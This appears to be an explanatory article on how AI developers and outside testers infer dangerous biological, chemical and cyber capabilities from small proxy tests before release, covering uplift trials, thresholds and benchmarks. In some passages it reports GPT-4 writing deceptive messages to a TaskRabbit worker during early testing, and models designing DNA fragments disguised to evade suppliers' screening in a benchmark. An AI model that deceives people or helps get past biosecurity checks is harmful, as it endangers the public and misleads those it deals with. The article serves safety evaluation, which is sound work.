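# Inferring dangerous AI capabilities from small-scale tests before release

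## What is inferred, and from what

Dangerous-capability evaluation tests an AI model, usually before its release, for abilities that could materially help someone cause severe harm. The main concerns are biological and chemical weapons and attacks on computer networks. Such an ability counts as a *dangerous capability* even if no one ever uses it to do damage. The tests are modest and consist of question sets, simulated company networks, harmless laboratory exercises, and trials with volunteers. A developer has to use the results to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards.

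OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave the non-profit SecureBio access to its new model GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the group sent its first findings after four days, received revised versions of the model on 6 November and submitted its final report a week later. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, about three weeks after SecureBio first got access. The same day, it published a *system card*, the report in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts on biology and chemistry, on cybersecurity and on "AI self-improvement", meaning the model's capacity to speed up AI research.

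### Why testers use stand-ins

Some industries can safely stage the harm they want to prevent. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gives the example of the US road-safety agency, which crashes cars into walls with dummies inside and shares the data with the public. Nobody can run a similar test of whether a chatbot could help someone start an epidemic. Asking a volunteer to grow a dangerous virus with the chatbot's help and release it would be a crime, and if the experiment succeeded, it would cause an epidemic.

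Testing a dangerous capability directly, even in part, carries risk. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) warned that a badly run test of whether a model can spread copies of itself could end with the copies actually spreading. They also pointed out that a question set good enough to measure a dangerous skill is good enough to train another model in it. The paper concerns harms on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and events of that size are too rare to yield the kind of failure rate an insurer would use.

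When testers cannot test a dangerous task directly, they use a *stand-in task*, or proxy, which is a safe, measurable task whose result they take as evidence about the dangerous one. Similarly, driving examiners watch a learner park and cross a roundabout to judge how the learner will cope with a wet motorway at night. Some stand-ins measure a *precursor*, a weaker ability that testers expect to appear before the dangerous one. They treat it as an early warning to put safeguards in place.

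### From a score to a harm

The reasoning behind a release decision goes from a score on a stand-in task to the model's ability, then to the uplift it gives a person, and then to harm in the world. The score is observed directly. Most of the rest is inferred, and the inference can go wrong at any step.

The first inference is from a model's test score to its ability. A high score can overstate that ability if the questions reward something else, such as memory of published answers. Researchers call this a problem of *construct validity*, which is whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A multiple-choice test on the highway code, for example, has little construct validity as a test of steering. A low score can understate a model's ability, because performance also depends on *elicitation*, meaning the prompting, tools, further training and number of attempts that testers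 use to get the model to show what it can do.

A model's test score can depend on how often it refuses to answer, as OpenAI demonstrated in October 2026 with GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved laboratories. It has the same weights (the numbers that define how a model works) as the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed only the limits on what the model answers and who may use it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3 percent on a set of questions about biological risk, while GPT-Rosalind-6, which refuses far fewer of them, scored 78.3 percent. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for knowledge that safety training may hide. For GPT-Rosalind-6, that score was 85.0 percent, the only one of the three above 80 percent, OpenAI's indicative threshold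 for "high" capability.

A model may have a dangerous ability and still be of little use to anyone. *Uplift* is how much better people do a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Their performance with those other resources is the *baseline*, usually measured in people with internet access but no AI model. The choice of baseline affects the measured uplift, just as a satnav helps a driver with no directions more than one with a decent map. A user may also ask the wrong question, fail to spot a wrong answer, or lack the manual skill the task requires. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues wrote in a February 2026 paper, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, that models do better and better on biology benchmarks, but "it remains unclear whether they uplift novice users".

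The most direct way to find out whether a model helps people do something dangerous is a *randomized controlled trial*, the method used to test drugs. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, then compare the two groups. *Statistical power* is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A trial with too few people can easily miss a real effect, so a null result from one is weak evidence that the model doesn't help. *External validity* is whether a result holds for people, tasks and settings other than those tested. It matters here because these trials also use stand-ins for the dangerous task. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. That study measured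 help with writing a protocol, which may not translate into success at carrying one out in a lab.

The remaining inference is from uplift to harm. It requires a *threat model*, a stated account of who would cause the harm, by what steps and with what resources. The account should identify the *bottleneck*, the step at which most attempts fail today. If burglars usually get into a shop but cannot open the safe, teaching them safe-cracking would increase losses far more than giving them a better floor plan. Large-scale violence also has bottlenecks. Shevlane and colleagues noted that even well-resourced terrorist groups set on extreme harm often fail.

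The chain of inference from test results to harm is longer in some fields than in others. In biology, a person has to do the laboratory work, so much of the argument depends on how much the model helps that person. In computer intrusion, a model can do the whole job itself, and the person may contribute little more than the instruction to begin. The user's skill therefore matters less than the model's ability, although defenders still affect whether any harm follows.

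### How the practice arose

In early 2023 the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release. The team wanted to know whether the models could acquire money and computing power and keep copies of themselves running. At one point the team had GPT-4 write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs. OpenAI and its outside testers separately tested GPT-4 on hacking tasks and on buying certain chemicals.

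*Model evaluation for extreme risks* followed that May, with 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities and institutes. It distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to use those abilities for harm. The paper listed nine capabilities to watch, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition and deception. It proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its makers' intentions. It also called on developers to write internal policies for acting on the results, and listed "overtrust in evaluations" among the method's limits.

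Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. All three use *thresholds*, which are levels of capability, fixed in advance, at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or restricted release. OpenAI's framework has two, High and Critical. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for biology and chemistry.

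### Who does the testing

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could replace this, because a company's own researchers know the model's design and have deeper access to it than outsiders do. The usual argument for having outsiders test the model as well is that these researchers work for a company with a product to launch.

The largest public body in the field is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has run evaluations since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems. AISI's American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its name until recently was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AP reported in November 2026 that CAISSI had about $10 million a year, roughly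 an eighth of AISI's budget, had no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research.

Several private groups also contribute to this work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which grew out of the Alignment Research Center's team, measures how long a task a model can complete on its own and how much models speed up AI research. SecureBio writes biology tests and runs them on unreleased models. RAND, the policy research organisation, works on threat models and safeguards. Active Site ran a laboratory trial with novices in 2025. SecureBio and RAND staff later reviewed the participants' transcripts and found, according to a summary by Homeland Security Newswire, that the models had frequently given incorrect advice.

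Outside evaluators can test only what developers choose to show them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported in September that the two companies might keep new models from AISI, and that Anthropic had already declined to share models twice within a month. OpenAI did let AISI test a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, the company told TRT Haber (*OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*), but AISI's cyber findings became public two weeks after the model's release. Some outside checks may become more regular. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies in a voluntary White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of December 2026.

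### When the models began to pass

At first, the test results were reassuring because the models failed most of the tasks. In late 2023, AISI found that the best systems completed fewer than 5 percent of software tasks that would take a person an hour or more. In early 2024, they completed just over 10 percent of apprentice-level cyber tasks.

When a test is easier than the real task, a model's failure on the test is evidence that it can't do the task, just as someone who can't swim a length of a pool can't swim the English Channel. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability in this way is called *ruling out*. It works only if the harm depends on the skill tested and the testers tried hard enough to draw that skill out. Passing an easy test is not enough for *ruling in*, which means showing that a model has the capability, because a swimmer who manages one length may or may not be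 able to cross the Channel. Easy tests were well suited to ruling out, and while models failed them, nobody had to settle what a pass would mean.

People with doctorates or equivalent experience score between 38 and 48 percent on AISI's chemistry and biology questions. Models first matched these experts on open-ended biology questions in 2024, and by late 2025 the best models exceeded the expert score by up to 60 percent. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete cyber tasks that normally require ten years' experience. AISI states in its report that the evaluations do not capture everything that determines real-world impact.

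By the end of 2026, comparisons with experts were no longer very informative. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 61 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems on which experts average 21.6 percent. SecureBio now also runs other tests, including the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, World-Class Biology and ReproBAIT, in which the model must rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers. The model did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on some of these and slightly worse on others. When scores are so far above the experts', it is hard to say what a difference of a few points would mean for a would-be attacker.

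AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would breach it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a successful run typically cost $168. It also reports that the models ran without their safeguards, that no security staff watched the network, and that a misconfigured router gave the attackers a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

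Two official readings of that result appeared together. AISI said the runs showed only the models' minimum capabilities. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said they were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". These readings can both be right. Better tools or bigger budgets might have raised the result, so the models may be more capable than their scores suggest. But that ability may not lead to harm at a real company, which may have people watching who would notice an intruder.

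Testers have responded by building tasks closer to the feared harm, and models still struggle with some of them. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) quotes two experts in pandemic science whom OpenAI invited to probe GPT-6.2 Astra, without its safeguards, for new biological threats. They found it weak at combining known concepts into anything novel. In another new exercise, the model ran several weeks' worth of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. OpenAI says it does not yet have an indicative threshold for concerning uplift on that exercise. Anthropic is in a similar position with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. The model improved on its predecessors, but Anthropic judged that it did not reach the second of the company's biology thresholds. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with the decision but asked what sort of higher number would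 have changed it.

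## Turning a feared harm into a testable question

The question "could this model help someone start an epidemic?" is too vague to test. It leaves open who the person is, what they already know, which part of the work would stop them today, and how much help would count. If testers do not settle these points first, they can end up with a score but no agreed level at which it becomes worrying, as OpenAI did with its simulated laboratory work.

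### Actor, outcome and bottleneck

A threat model supplies the missing details. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares it to a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the rungs are what the actor needs to get there, such as money, expertise, materials and staff. Every actor already has some of the rungs, and an AI model may add more.

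The same answer can be harmless to give one person and dangerous to give another. A good explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use to someone without uranium or centrifuges, but a state that has both and lacks some specialised know-how could gain a great deal from it. CSIS therefore counts a capability as dangerous only if it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm, however impressive the skill may look.

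To build a threat model, testers name the actor and the outcome, list the steps between them, and ask which steps the actor could already manage without the model. A test is most informative when it targets the step that most limits the actor. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists steps for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Its chemical and biological list runs from choosing an agent and a target, through acquiring resources, production and weaponization, to deployment and getting past defences. Its nuclear list has no production step because the scenario is about smuggling stolen material across a border.

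Finding the bottleneck is harder than listing the steps, because there are so few attacks to learn from. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Most of these graduates presumably don't carry out attacks because they don't want to kill, and a chatbot doesn't give them that desire. The worry is about people who do want to kill but lack the skill.

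### Novices and experts

The right test depends on who might cause the harm. A test for novices has to include the basics, such as working out what to ask, and it needs participants who know similarly little. A trained biologist may be stuck on only one step, so a better test would target that step and might measure the time saved. Trained people also differ widely, which makes small groups hard to match. To address this, testers can give each biologist two similar tasks, one with the model and one without, with half of them using the model first. For an expert team trying to make something new, there may be no ready-made task, in which case testers rely on the judgement of specialists.

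How much a model helps also depends on the user's expertise. A model that explains textbook methods clearly could help a novice a lot and a virologist hardly at all. If a model's advice is brilliant but unreliable, it could help the virologist far more, since only the virologist would spot the mistakes.

Some people argue that testers should worry about experts first. Experts know what to ask, can tell a good answer from a bad one, and have the manual skill to act on it, so they should be able to use a new ability before novices can. By the time a trial shows novices succeeding, experts may have benefited for a long time, in which case a threshold set at novice success would come too late to serve as a warning. History gives this argument some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory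 probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

The main counterargument is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means. That would be 300 potential attackers among 300 million people, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. Even if every expert attacker succeeded, novices would pose an equal threat once one in 1,500 novice attackers succeeded. These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out the many people with a first degree and some laboratory experience. But they show that both sides can be right, since experts probably become more dangerous earlier, and novices may account for more of the danger once models are good enough to guide them through an attack.

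Gupta and colleagues exclude trained people from their study. They argue that experts can already plan an attack, so including them would inflate the measured effect, and that safety policies concern people whom a model *newly* enables. The first reason is weak because a comparison group of equally trained people would control for what experts already know. Aum Shinrikyo also shows that trained people face bottlenecks. The second reason is a fair reading of some developer thresholds, but others are explicitly about expert teams.

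### The wording of developers' thresholds

The three largest developers each have at least two levels for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's levels are in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July. OpenAI's are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) said in May was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind's levels, which also cover radiological and nuclear weapons, are in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April.

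| Level | Who gets the help | What they could then do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Develop and deploy a *novel* weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
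| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or the model working alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole production cycle with no human help | Not stated |
| Google, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Carry out attacks with "significant but not severe" harm | No generative AI |
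| Google, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |

The lower levels at Anthropic and OpenAI are about novices and known weapons, and the upper levels are mostly about experts and new weapons. Google's two levels involve the same actors but differ in the amount of harm. The baselines also differ. A tester who gives the comparison group today's internet, with AI-written summaries at the top of the search results, uses a more generous baseline than any stated in the table and will tend to measure less uplift.

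Thresholds for dangerous capabilities depend on a few vague words. Under CB-1 a model must "significantly" help, and under OpenAI's High level the help must be "meaningful". Neither word specifies whether a tester should react when success rates rise from 1 percent to 2 percent, or only when they reach 50 percent. "Novice" is just as vague, since people with biology and physics degrees both have a basic technical background but would perform very differently at a laboratory bench. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the High level because it could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them.

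The cyber thresholds have similar gaps. Google's applies to a model that gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks", which leaves a tester to decide what is sufficient. OpenAI's High level depends on whether a model can automate attacks or the discovery of usable flaws, but the same critic pointed out that models might make human hackers far more effective before they automate anything. It is also not fixed how sure a developer has to be that a model meets a threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, which is much easier to conclude than that the model has them.

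In footnotes to CB-2, Anthropic defines "catastrophic" as having consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, and a well-resourced team as one with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes. It puts the number of specialists in question in the hundreds. Until May 2026, the threshold concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet, because a model could save an expert team months of work without being able to replace its best scientist.

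The companies admit that they rely on judgement. Google expects its assessments to "involve some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic no longer commits to particular tests in advance, and since October 2024 has required its staff to make a case that a model is far enough from a threshold. It argues that a test fixed in advance may miss new risks or signal danger too early. This approach is reasonable when tests go out of date within months, but it means an outsider can't check a release against a number the company named beforehand.

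### The Threshold Exceedance Framework

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, tried to quantify these terms. Their Threshold Exceedance Framework sets criteria for the people tested, the harm considered and the help the model gives.

Participants in the biology part must have completed at least one college course in microbiology or a related life science, but must not have a degree in the field. The team argues that people with less training could not act on a model's instructions. The nuclear part has no minimum course requirement, because ordinary physics courses teach little about smuggling. Attack scenarios must aim to cause 100 or more casualties or, in the nuclear case, to obtain weapons material. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, a lone attacker has $7,500 to spend.

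The team tried the framework on an unreleased model with 527 volunteers, who wrote attack plans but never carried them out. One group spent a day planning with only a search engine, and another spent a day planning with the model. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. The team measured two kinds of help. *Generative uplift* is help in making a plan from scratch, which they measured by comparing first-day plans written with and without the model. *Revisionist uplift* is help in improving an existing plan, which they measured by comparing the third group's plans before and after revision.

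Experts who did not know which plans involved the model then scored each step for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. Uplift counted as "material" only if a score rose by at least a tenth of its scale and the rise was statistically significant. Generative and revisionist uplift both had to meet these conditions. The framework also has three supporting criteria: whether the model teaches at the level of an experienced PhD, whether it gives practical technical instructions, and whether the finished plans are likely enough to work.

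The results depended heavily on how the harm was defined. The model passed the expert-teaching criterion in all four fields, with experts rating between 19 and 69 percent of the sampled conversations at expert level or better. The team found material uplift only for radiological weapons, so a policy triggered by better plans would have applied in one field, rather than the four where expert-level instruction was found. Generative and revisionist uplift also moved significantly in opposite directions in at least one field. Technical experts estimated that radiological plans written with the model from the start had an average 28 percent chance of delivering the weapon, compared with 17 percent for plans revised with it.

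However, no group revised its plans without the model. The third group had four more hours to work on plans they had already slept on, and most people would improve a plan under those conditions, so some of the revisionist uplift may come from the second day rather than the model. Requiring both kinds of uplift could also understate a model's help, since a model could greatly help people starting from nothing and still fall short of "material" because it added little to existing plans.

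The numerical thresholds still depend on judgement. The team chose those for the two teaching criteria in discussion with experts, and based those for the likelihood of delivering a weapon on past plots. Attackers used the agent in 23 of 89 known biological plots but in only 3 of 42 radiological ones, so the threshold is 26 percent for biological weapons and 7 percent for radiological ones. The radiological plans, at 23 percent, exceeded their own threshold but would have fallen short of the biological one. The framework makes these choices visible, so critics can dispute them.

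### From an epidemic to a laboratory exercise

Suppose the feared harm is that one person deliberately starts an outbreak of a known virus. This person is a novice with a little college biology, not much money and no access to a professional laboratory. Without the model, they have search engines, textbooks and instructional videos. The steps are roughly those in the biological list above. Suppose also that the bottleneck is production, because laboratory work depends on practical skills that are hard to learn from reading. As a stand-in for production, testers can have volunteers practise similar techniques on harmless material. The testable question is then whether novices with the model can complete more of the laboratory steps for making a known virus than novices with only the internet.

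A trial can answer that once the testers have fixed how much experience a novice may have, how long participants get, and how large a difference would matter. They also have to decide what "more of the steps" means. Someone who completes four steps out of five has not made a virus, so the number of people who finish the whole sequence is a closer measure of the feared harm. But if almost nobody finishes, that number will barely change even when a model gets people much further along, so testers would need to count completed steps to see the effect.

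The question leaves out the steps before and after the laboratory work. Testers give participants their materials, whereas an attacker would have to obtain them without attracting attention. When scientists rebuilt the horsepox virus from made-to-order DNA in 2017, the DNA alone cost about $100,000, according to Transformer. That is many times the budget of the lone attacker in the Amazon study. Some suppliers also check orders against lists of dangerous sequences.

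The release step is also missing, and people who completed the earlier steps have failed at it. Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and planned to spread it as an aerosol, but in 1995 its members instead punctured plastic bags of the liquid with umbrella tips on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 14 people, while an aerosol could have killed hundreds or more. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of weapons development is "a little less well understood", and most biological evaluations concentrate on design and production.

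These omissions can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A trial overstates the danger if novices do well in the laboratory but could never have bought the materials. A trial confined to laboratory work understates the danger if the model is mediocre at that work but good at logistics.

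## Choosing stand-in tasks

Testers commonly use four kinds of stand-in: question sets, tasks that a model does on its own with software tools, simulated computer networks, and laboratory work on harmless material. The more realistic kinds usually cost more and take longer, so testers can't repeat them for every new model.

### Four kinds of stand-in

| Stand-in | Cost and speed | Realism | What a good result supports |
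|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Slow to write, cheap to repeat; results in days | Low, because the question already sets out the problem | The model has knowledge that the dangerous task requires |
| Task with tools | Needs a software set-up and a way to mark the work; results in days | Medium, because the model has to produce something that works, at least on a computer | The model can do a particular step |
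| Simulated network | Months to build, hours per attempt | High for the intrusion, lower for the defenders' response | The model can break into a network of this kind |
| Harmless laboratory work | Months with volunteers, and the most expensive | High for manual work, though the material and setting are safe | People or machines can do the physical work with the model's help |

Once experts have written a question set, testers can use it to test any new model. SecureBio had access to unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026. In that time it ran four question sets and two groups of tool tasks, and three of its biologists spent about 22 hours questioning the model by hand.

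A model that can answer questions about a job may not be able to do it, so some tests give models tools and a task to complete. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) sets three tasks that correspond to steps on one path to a hazardous DNA sequence. Models must design short DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, disguise fragments so that suppliers' safety checks miss them, and write code that makes a laboratory robot join fragments together. A program marks the work. For comparison, the team paid biologists $200 a task, or about $7,000 for the 34 attempts it scored, to try the same tasks without AI for up to five hours each. The biologists averaged between 20 and 33 percent, depending on the task, and every model that attempted a task beat the median biologist. RAND has also used tool tasks, testing whether seven models could pick suitable biological design software for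 a given job.

Breaking into a network is already done on a computer, so a simulation can come close to the real thing. AISI's Zero Energy simulation took a long time to build but was cheap to run. It differed from a real network mainly in having no security staff.

Laboratory work is the only one of the four stand-in tasks that tests manual skill, but it is slow. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Active Site took six months to publish the results of its trial with 153 novices, and four leading models with better biological abilities came out in the meantime.

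A robot can sometimes take the volunteers' place. Liu and colleagues had an older OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, write instructions for a robot to assemble a harmless piece of DNA. All three attempts worked, a higher success rate than in simulation. The team suspects the model did not always check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory a person ran each script and passed the error messages back to the model until the script worked. Three attempts are very few, but they show that a more realistic test can also be easier.

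### The Virology Capabilities Test and DualChem

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is a widely used set of 322 questions about practical work with viruses, including how to isolate them, manipulate their genes and grow tissue cultures. The questions emphasize troubleshooting failed experiments, and some use images. They cover fundamentals as well as tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and rarely find in a textbook. SecureBio chose methods that could be used for both medicine and weapons, but left out general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous.

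The expert average of about 22 percent comes from three dozen leading specialists who took parts of the test in 2025. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 percent in April 2026, more than any of the experts. Only one earlier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had outscored every expert. In May, Hindustan Times gave a range of 55 to 61 percent for the latest models, and GPT-6.2 Astra's later score is at the top of that range. It is unclear why the May figures are higher than SecureBio's April figures, but the two sets may cover different questions, because SecureBio also runs a version of the test without images.

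SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 at least ten times and gives a margin of error of only 0.3 points. Repeating the test shows how consistent the model is on these 322 questions, but a different set of 322 equally difficult questions could easily change the score by a few points.

A model that beats the experts can still be unreliable. GPT-5.5 got nearly half the questions wrong, and GPT-6.2 Astra got about four in ten wrong.

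Since the test leaves out the most hazardous material, a high score might be weak evidence of what a model knows about the viruses people worry about most. SecureBio wrote the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test to fill that gap, with similar questions about pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7 percent on it. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but this score gives no sign that the model lacks knowledge of the more dangerous material.

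DualChem does a similar job for chemistry. The data company Scale AI developed it with CAISSI, the US government's testing centre, and published it in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts selected its 600 questions, which cover subjects such as designing and making molecules, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. The questions are realistic and their answers could serve good or bad purposes, whereas most earlier tests used openly harmful requests. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which typically got about 50 percent of the questions right. The best got about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

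Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. Measuring that uplift requires a baseline to compare accuracy against.

### What passing and failing show

An attack that requires several steps can't succeed more often than its hardest step. If people using a model complete one necessary step 2 percent of the time, the whole attack will succeed at most 2 percent of the time, however much the model helps with the rest. If they complete that step 95 percent of the time, the attack's success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 95 percent, depending on the other steps. Failure at a necessary step is therefore evidence against the danger, but success isn't enough to show that the danger exists.

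A model's failure at a step is reassuring only if an attacker needs that step. If a model can't disguise DNA fragments, an attacker may still find a supplier that never checks its orders, or pay someone else to do the hard part. Even a 2 percent success rate may be too high if many people try.

The difficulty of the test also matters. Suppose testers think there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, and they can choose between an easy test and a hard one. With invented pass rates, their estimate would change as follows.

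| | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 99% | 60% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Hard test | 80% | 5% | 64% | 2.3% |

Passing the easy test barely changes the estimate, because most harmless models pass too. Passing the hard test is much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous, but failing it is weaker evidence of safety than failing the easy test, since a dangerous model fails the hard test one time in five.

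In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Righetti (2024) argued that developers were relying too much on easy tests. If a model knows a lot of virology, sceptics can reply that it may not be able to fix a failing experiment. If it can, they can reply that a beginner may still not know what to ask it. If beginners succeed in a laboratory, they can reply that perhaps the virus was too easy to make or the laboratory too well equipped. Developers would keep moving to harder tests without agreeing on which result should make them act. Righetti warned that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures.

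He was largely right about the scores. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 without proof that their models were dangerous, because they could no longer rule it out. So a pass on an easy test can lead to action if a developer has decided in advance to treat doubt as a reason for caution. Halting development is harder to justify on that basis because it is so costly.

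Righetti's solution, set out on the blog Planned Obsolescence, was to start from the most convincing test imaginable and work backwards. In his example, non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI model and half with only the internet. Each gets $50,000, about three months and a secure laboratory with the equipment of a garage lab. They have to find the method, buy the equipment, get past suppliers' identity checks and learn the manual skills themselves.

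With as many participants as Active Site had, the participants' budgets alone would total about $7.7 million, roughly three-quarters of CAISSI's annual budget. The laboratory stage would take far longer than the three weeks between SecureBio's first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and the model's release. Righetti accepted that his exact design might be impractical or unethical. He also left open whether a success rate of 5 percent would be enough to cause alarm, or whether it would have to reach 50 percent.

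One commenter doubted that manual skills were much of an obstacle, because they had learned to use a pipette as a high-school intern. The commenter added that people with radical beliefs and a science degree aren't so hard to find. If the commenter is right, a model that passes the knowledge tests is more worrying than Righetti's sceptics think, and there is less need to wait for the expensive trial.

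More recent evidence supports using harder questions. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. They found that many tasks in these tests now give testers little information, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk.

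### Checking a stand-in against other tasks

Testers usually choose a stand-in because experts think it resembles the dangerous task. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to check that resemblance with data. They would rate each task on a list of features and compare the ratings to get a similarity score. Their example uses 18 ratings, covering the type of thinking, the fields of knowledge, the resources and the risks involved. Researchers would then measure how much a model helps people with various tasks, and see whether the amount it helps on one task predicts the amount it helps on similar ones.

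The team suggests requiring an out-of-sample R² above, for example, 0.25 before anyone extends the results to less similar tasks. R² is the share of the variation in results that a prediction accounts for, and "out-of-sample" means that researchers check the prediction on data they did not use to build it. This is a low bar, since a prediction could pass it and leave nearly three-quarters of the variation unexplained. In their appendix, the team instead recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25, which is much weaker because it corresponds to an R² of only about 0.06.

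In a worked example in the appendix, the stand-in task is to design a protocol for making a harmless protein, and the target task is to plan how to acquire biological materials that could have a harmful use. The two tasks have a similarity of 0.78, from which the team calculates an 88 percent chance that the stand-in would meet the correlation requirement. But the formula uses values assumed for illustration. With the same values, two tasks with no similarity would have a 68 percent chance, so the similarity of 0.78 adds only 20 percentage points.

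The two tasks differ by 0.2 or less on 14 of the 18 ratings, which appear to use a scale from 0 to 1. They differ by 0.4 to 0.6 on the other four, the risk ratings, which include how easily someone would detect the activity and how far the effects could spread. Any safe stand-in will differ from a dangerous task in much the same way. This difference matters if a model doesn't help as much with work that someone has to hide, which the similarity score doesn't measure.

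The main weakness is that researchers must also measure uplift on the target task, which they can't do if the target is making a weapon. Even partial attempts run into legal trouble. Hindustan Times reports that a Microsoft team designed 76,000 altered DNA sequences for dangerous pathogens to show that they could get past suppliers' checks. The team never made any of them to test whether they worked, after being warned that others might interpret this as developing bioweapons.

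Researchers can compare a stand-in only with other tasks that are safe enough to test, so they still have to judge whether the results apply to the dangerous task. The comparison could still expose bad stand-ins. If scores on virology questions don't predict success with a harmless virus, they probably won't predict success with a dangerous one. In Active Site's trial, models gave novices no significant help in the laboratory, which suggests that the scores may not predict success even with a harmless virus.

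### How a test can measure the wrong thing

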